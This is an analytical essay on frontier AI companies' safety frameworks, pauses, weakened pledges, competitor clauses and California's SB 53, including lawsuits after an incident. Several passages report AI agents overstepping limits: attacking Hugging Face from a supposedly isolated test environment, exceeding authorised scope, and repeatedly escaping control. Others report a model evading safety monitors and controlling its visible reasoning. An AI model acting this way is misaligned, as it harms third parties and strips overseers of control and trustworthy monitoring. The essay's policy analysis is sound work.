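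OpenAI did make substantial sacrifices. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. These sacrifices are hard to reconcile with the idea that frameworks are only for show, even if the company decided for itself how much was enough.

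The evidence for the release decision came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework gives no figure to judge that rate against. In simulations modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while Sol did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards.

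OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. But those monitors were one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, and no outside body had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, which is different from letting them decide whether the safeguards were good enough or confirm that the pauses took place.

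It is also unclear whether the Critical rule caused the two-week pause. In its August post, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September, it wrote that it had paused certain training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its infrastructure more secure. Neither post gives the dates of the pause. If the pause began before 7 August, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical, the rule is very unlikely to have caused it.

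### The shelved successor

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September 2026. The model was due for release in October but had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

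Under its framework, OpenAI must minimise the risk that a misaligned model at High or above causes severe harm. One argument it can offer is that the model consistently follows instructions. A model that keeps exceeding its authority would undermine that argument, so we would expect a company following the framework to shelve it. This doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders shelved the model because of the framework. Their reasoning is not public, and outsiders have neither the test results nor the version of the model that failed.

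Staff pressure is another possible explanation, though it may not be separate from the framework. A researcher who objects to a release has a stronger case if she can point to a rule the company has published. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so its current product would still be new if it waited, and another incident might have hurt sales of both models.

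### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* noted that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Some headlines described this as a pause in releases, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Scripps article also mentions "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches, although Anthropic had continued to release new models in the preceding months.

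Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei said no incident or credible concern had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work and to set up more secure computing clusters. In February, it had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. The episode is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes choose to delay a model for safety, but not that it will follow a safety rule when it would rather not.

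Nobody outside Anthropic could easily confirm the delay, because a company can decide when to start a training run without telling anyone. Anthropic also had other plausible reasons for it. Better security protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public, and Amodei used the same essay to call for laws that would bind his competitors. He argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by 8% around the announcement, HuffPost Greece reported, citing the Financial Times. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise makes it harder to assume that investors punish caution.

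### Telling the causes apart

A delay reduces risk whatever the reason, but the reason matters for predicting what the company will do next time. A company that delayed because of its framework should act the same way when another model crosses the threshold, even if nobody is watching, while one that delayed because of publicity may be less careful once journalists lose interest.

The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI had a rule that required a halt at Critical, whereas Anthropic had given up its unilateral promise. Anthropic still stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two companies responded in much the same way to similar incidents, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the wording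 of their promises. But this is a sample of two, and Anthropic may also have been following OpenAI's example.

Each possible cause should leave different evidence:

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The framework | Dated records in which staff classify the model and cite the rule before anyone orders a pause; similar decisions in cases that never became public |
| Publicity | Action soon after press coverage, and less action on equally serious problems that stayed private |
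| Liability | Legal advice that came before the decision; measures that match what a law or a regulator demands |
| Staff pressure | Written objections or threats to resign, followed by a change of course |
| Commercial interest | Delays when few sales are at stake; security work that mainly protects the company's own assets |

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for several of these. The blogger Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its role because Hugging Face had already gone public. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. This legal pressure came too late to explain OpenAI's first measures in July, but it could have influenced later ones. OpenAI also had legal duties to consider, and in May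 it had published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The models had also attacked OpenAI's own network, so the company would have wanted to contain them even if it cared only about its own security.

The most useful evidence would come from cases outsiders have never heard of: models that came close to a threshold, and decisions where following the framework would have hurt the business and ignoring it would have gone unnoticed. Companies have much more reason to announce a damaging pause than a decision not to pause, so the public cases probably make them look more compliant than they are. Some of the missing records should already exist, because OpenAI's framework commits it to documenting what its Safety Advisory Group decides and why. With those records, an investigator could establish whether the group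 had invoked the Critical rule before the two-week pause began, and whether OpenAI's leaders had ever overruled the group.

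## What happens when a framework stands in a company's way?

Companies rarely have to break the rules in their safety frameworks, because they can rewrite those rules. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic explains in its public log of policy versions that the extra time let its testers better draw out the models' abilities. The next version extended the interval to six months.

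This may have been a sensible correction, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but it also relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just failed to keep. The company volunteered the information, so outsiders could at least argue about it. The same doubt applies, with more at stake, to larger revisions by four developers in 2025 and 2026.

### Looser wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording. xAI's two versions date from February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 that September.

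| Subject | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside tests of safeguards | A commitment to have external testers attack them | No commitment; xAI "may" show vetted testers unredacted publications |
| xAI: telling law enforcement | "Immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
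| Google DeepMind: threshold for cyberattacks | Two levels with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind: the written case that a model is safe | Staff "will" update it | Staff "may" update it if monitoring shows a need |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: rivals' models | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

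Most of xAI's changes affect its obligations to outsiders. If xAI had released a model in the spring of 2025 without any external test of its safeguards, a critic could have accused it of breaking a promise, but after August it could do the same without breaking any promise.

Google DeepMind's changes make it harder to say when a model has crossed a threshold. Version 2.0 of its framework gave an example of crossing one, in which AI tools doubled the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. Under version 3.0, the company could compare the same progress with a more recent, faster period and conclude that the acceleration was modest.

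Stelling and colleagues' comparison lists only losses, which would make almost any revision look bad. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework. The company covered more kinds of risk while making several of its rules less exact. xAI's August version protects whistleblowers who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety and specifies how much access outside reviewers would get. The comparison doesn't show whether either provision was new.

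Stelling and colleagues accept that looser public wording does not necessarily mean weaker practice. They object that neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether practice had weakened.

### A footnote in Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's level 3 safeguards include a security standard that specifies which thieves the company must be able to stop. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees whom a capable government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model's weights for money.

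Anthropic first had to meet the standard later that month, for Claude Opus 4. There is a reasonable case for the edit, which the company called "a minor revision". A skilled employee with legitimate access is among the hardest thieves to stop, and the security team may have learned while building the protections that the company had promised too much. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. If it couldn't, it complied by narrowing the standard just before having to meet it.

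They could at least see the edit, because Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every changed word marked. The log's entry for version 2.2 lists no rule that Anthropic tightened in exchange.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

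The April 2025 revision also introduced a Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI staff must describe planned protections to the company's Safety Advisory Group. But the earlier framework had promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, and Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the new version.

Meta's threshold requires a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model may stay below it if another company's model can already enable the same catastrophe. Anthropic has had a competitor clause since 2023. According to GovAI, the clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the way to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, it covered any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall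 risk and press the US government to act.

Such clauses have some logic behind them. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, one company's strict filters prevent little harm and still annoy honest customers. The FMF has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

The trouble starts when several companies have such clauses. Suppose companies A and B sell equally capable models. Attackers who want help with a weapon get past A's filters in 1% of attempts and past B's in 3%. What happens next depends on the wording of the clause they share:

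| Each company may | A's first move | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Match its rival | Loosens to 3% | Both at 3% |
| Be up to one point worse than its rival | Loosens to 4% | No natural end: B goes to 5%, A to 6%, B to 7% |
| Loosen its filters but stay safer than its rival | Loosens to just under 3% | A just under 3%, B at 3% |

Under the middle rule, each company can truthfully report at every step that its model adds only a little to the risk its rival's model already poses. After four moves, attackers succeed against B more than twice as often as at the start. Google DeepMind's provision comes closest to the middle rule, because Stelling and colleagues found no method in it for weighing the extra risk. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective works like the last rule and prevents this repeated weakening of safeguards. Even then, A gives up most of its advantage. In a market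 with ten companies, the least careful one would set the level of protection for every company whose clause allowed it.

A company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside. In version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to be sure how competitors are behaving. A company eager to launch has a reason to assume that its rivals' safeguards are weak. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to go ahead in which comparisons with rivals play a major role. Ordinary decisions need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

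### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0, in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

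GovAI's comparison of the two versions shows that some of the old commitments became recommendations or disappeared:

- protection of model weights against theft by states is now something Anthropic recommends to the industry;
- Anthropic specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to look two levels ahead;
- radiological and nuclear risks are gone, along with references to cyber operations, and Anthropic gave no explanation for this in the policy.

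Anthropic kept its level 3 protections and added several new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which covers its public models and some internal ones and explains why it is going ahead despite the risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. If a rival has more effective safeguards, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

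The competitor clause changed too. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and adopts stricter safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both used the old clause, each would start strict and have no excuse to loosen unless the other did. With the new clause, both would start lower and could wait for the other to move. The starting point may therefore determine which safeguards they end up with, even when the companies and the risks are the same.

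Anthropic (2026) gave detailed reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. It said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

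GovAI reports that the policy also changed because the old version discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If those consequences can influence whether Anthropic makes the declaration, this admission is also an argument for having someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Was it a promise?

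People who had relied on the pledge disagreed with Anthropic about what it had meant. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that Anthropic employees had told him they would revise the policy as they learned more, which he considered "drastically different" from a promise that depends on what other companies do.

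Both have a point, since the competitor clause was in the text, but in a footnote, while the pledge was in the first sentence. Karnofsky also wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started around February 2025, three months before Anthropic repeated the pledge in version 2.2. Readers in May 2025 had no way of knowing that a senior person at the company wanted to remove the pledge.

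In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by any AI company worthless. GovAI's researchers were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. This defence is rather uncomfortable, since it means the best-informed readers had already discounted the pledge while others took it at face value.

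### A threshold that moved

The strongest reason for suspicion is the timing of one change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case would identify the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case at either level.

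One can read this charitably. A threshold that depends on subjective judgements is a bad one, and Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as the announcement. Even so, a company has most to gain from dropping a requirement when that requirement is about to apply.

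Anthropic soon told investors that it had met the higher threshold, in a filing of 10 November 2026 quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the progress it expected from future models and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The decision may have come late. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

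Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and have at least one outsider review its Risk Reports. It must delay its work only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it alone decides when to do so.

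### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops, the others carry on, and those with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The careful company loses access to the most advanced models, and with it much of its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. A pause would make that company's models safer but could leave the world worse off. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

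The problem is real, but the argument depends on the company being more careful than whoever overtakes it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will stop, even if each would prefer that they all stopped.

The defence is also much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it argues for slowing down and announces Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If Amodei is right, a six-week delay would not hand the lead to a Chinese developer, though another American company might take it. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

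A pledge to pause can also be useful before any pause happens. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against biological misuse, because staff knew that a launch depended on them. Non-binding goals may not have the same effect. GovAI adds that an actual pause would be a credible signal of danger and might prompt other companies and governments to act, whereas a Risk Report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would attract much less attention.

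On balance, GovAI nonetheless came to favor the revision. Its researchers thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option because a company relying on the competitor clause would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. That seems right about the pledge, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so little. GovAI suggests modest commitments that would not have depended on what rivals did, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

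GovAI also feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own frameworks. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Anthropic can't have started the trend, since OpenAI's clause predates version 3.0 by ten months and Google DeepMind's by five. The institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither company offered to pause first or defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it could end.

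### How an outsider could tell learning from weakening

At a minimum, a company should keep a record of changes to its framework. Anthropic's log is the most useful of those discussed here, but it has redlines only for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for the two biggest revisions, 2.0 and 3.0, so readers had to compare the versions themselves or wait for someone like GovAI to do it. Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of one goal, to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. The entry also gives the target date (1 January 2027), the completion date (6 October 2026) and the bounties Anthropic used for the comparison, so outsiders can see what the company promised and ask whether the comparison was fair.

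A company's stated reasons for changing its framework need to be specific enough to be proved wrong. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that readers could have taken its AI research threshold to mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and that it meant the former, which anyone can check against the old wording. In version 3.3, it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a reason that could justify moving the threshold in either direction. The best reasons would point to evidence the company did not have when it wrote the old rule.

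Advance notice gives critics time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before its effective date, so it can announce and apply a change on the same day. If it had published its edit on insiders a month before the edit took effect, security experts could have asked about it before Claude Opus 4 was released. A company could also agree to judge any model already in testing by the old version of its framework, with an exception for real emergencies. Outside an emergency, it would then gain nothing by changing a rule at the last minute.

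Approval by someone other than management would help too. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can only advise. Google DeepMind leaves the review of its updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name. Neither company needs outside consent, and an approving body that sees only management's arguments may do little to stop a change.

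Even good procedures would leave some cases unclear. In those cases, it helps to ask which pending decision the old rule would have affected. Anthropic's March 2025 revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, which a company seeking an easier launch would be unlikely to do voluntarily. The edit on insiders and the replacement of the AI research threshold are harder to defend on this test, because in both cases Anthropic was close to the point where the old wording would have constrained it.

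## Does writing the frameworks into law make them binding?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of what it says. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated privacy policies similarly. A company can promise its customers very little privacy, but the commission can take action if the company breaks its promises.

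The technique suits legislators who lack technical staff. They don't have to decide how much help with a virus is too much, or amend the statute whenever testers find a better method, and they can still penalise a company that breaks its promises. But such a law is only as strict as the company's document, which the company can rewrite.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only large frontier developers need a framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

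The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of third parties, the security of its model weights and the dangers of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

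SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety on any of the ten topics. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company could probably meet the requirement on third parties by writing that it brings in outside assessors when it finds them useful.

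SB 53 also requires a company to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The FMF's guidance might count as such practices, since the FMF claims to describe an industry consensus. But a company only has to explain its approach to them, so SB 53 does not turn the guidance into law.

The statute also sets deadlines:

| What the company must provide | When | Who sees it |
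|---|---|---|
| A changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| A transparency report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | On or before release | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
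| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

SB 53's deadline for transparency reports addresses the kind of delay that occurred with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google might still have been able to argue that the deadline did not apply, because the law does not count a release made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Google called that version experimental.

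Companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years so an investigator could recover it later.

The rules on amendments are much weaker. A company can change its framework without approval or advance notice, and the statute does not specify what makes a justification adequate. A company could loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the law because it requires the company to publish a change on or before the day it takes effect. A court might hold a company to the old version until the new one is published, but the statute does not settle this.

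Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a court would have to decide whether releasing a model without a promised safeguard is one violation or several, for example one for each day the model stays available.

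The Attorney General also has to find out about the breach, probably from an insider. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53. But if a company's framework is vague, an engineer who sees something dangerous may have no violation to report.

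### Whose law is it?

Legislators openly built on what the companies already did. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they credit the major developers with establishing published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but complain that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. The findings document the kind of step from company practice to statute that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues.

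There is also some evidence that industry weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill and dropped provisions on safety and liability after technology companies lobbied against it. That alone would not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. OpenAI still opposed SB 53, so the law was not what every large developer wanted.

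OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company may have learned from the incident, but it was also facing questions from several attorneys general, and a stronger law would bind its rivals too.

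### Two companies and one dangerous model

Suppose companies A and B develop equally capable models and run the same tests. In a trial, novices with either model complete 45% of the steps towards a known pathogen, compared with 30% for novices without one. Testers then get past either model's safeguards in 3% of attempts. Both companies release their models anyway.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
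| Threshold in the framework | A gain of 10 percentage points in a novice trial | "Significant" help to novices |
| Safeguards required above it | Attacks succeed in no more than 1% of attempts | "Appropriate" measures |
| Test results | 15 points; 3% | 15 points; 3% |
| Breach of its own framework | Yes | Hard to prove |

The Attorney General could prove the case against A with two test reports. B would answer that its experts looked at the 15 points and did not find them significant, or that they considered the filters appropriate. To win against B, the Attorney General would probably need internal records showing that B's staff had concluded the opposite, or that B had skipped a step its framework promised. Although the two models are equally dangerous, only A is likely to pay a penalty, because it made the clearer promise.

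Even A could easily avoid a breach by raising its limit from 1% to 5% before the release, then publishing the change with a justification within 30 days. The only consequence for A under the law would be an embarrassing explanation, which B would not have to give.

A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to write "may" and "as appropriate", terms that many frameworks used before any law applied to them. It is unclear whether SB 53 has made this worse. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording in August and September 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law on 29 September. The bill had been public since January, so their lawyers may have anticipated it, but competition would explain the timing just as well.

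A company can also limit its legal exposure by dividing its commitments between two documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document separate from their main safety policy, though this may simply gather the legal requirements in one place. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If only the compliance document counts as that framework, the company can keep its more ambitious promises in the main policy without risking a penalty under SB 53 for breaking them.

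Several things limit the incentive to be vague. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If B's staff have found its filters poor, B cannot safely tell the public that they are excellent. A company that already has a precise rule must publish a justification for replacing it with a vague one. Stelling and colleagues favour explicit risk tolerances partly because a stated figure makes later weakening visible.

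Precision can also protect a company. If A's safeguards had met the 1% limit, A could have shown its compliance immediately, while B would depend on how a court interpreted "appropriate". Outside graders such as the Future of Life Institute's experts mark companies down for vagueness. Engineers also need a clear target, although a company can give them a number in an internal document that nobody else sees. None of this forces a company to be precise, but the legislature could do so by requiring a measurable test for every threshold, while still letting the company choose the number.

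### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a model at the High level for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required. If the allegation is true, OpenAI also violated SB 53 and could face millions of dollars in fines, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

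OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement, including its Safety Advisory Group's, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

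The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, a cautious choice that activated some safeguards. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, but there it proceeded as if the model fell short of the threshold, which excused the company from other safeguards.

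The complaint also raises the question, which SB 53 leaves open, of whether the system card changed the framework's rule or only explained it. If it changed the rule, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification; otherwise, it had nothing more to do. A company that can choose between these descriptions has a reason to call every change a clarification. OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading would not excuse a breach, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework. A court might still decide that the reading was correct.

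The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By December 2026 there was no public finding, penalty or dismissal. The Midas Project's founder called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Such low requirements may also make violations hard to prove, since OpenAI's strongest defence was the ambiguity of a document it had written.

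### California turns to older laws

SB 53 did not require a report to the state when hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for more than two days and broke in. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

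State officials therefore used other powers first. On 4 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the whole industry.

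California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

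The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, since that law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, but the complaint's opening pages do not allege such a breach.

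OpenAI disputes the accusations. Its spokesperson told reporters that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation, pointing to several briefings it had given Bonta's office. No court has ruled on either claim.

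SB 53 provides only a penalty when a company breaks its framework, while the older laws offer other remedies too. In the lawsuit, California is asking the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

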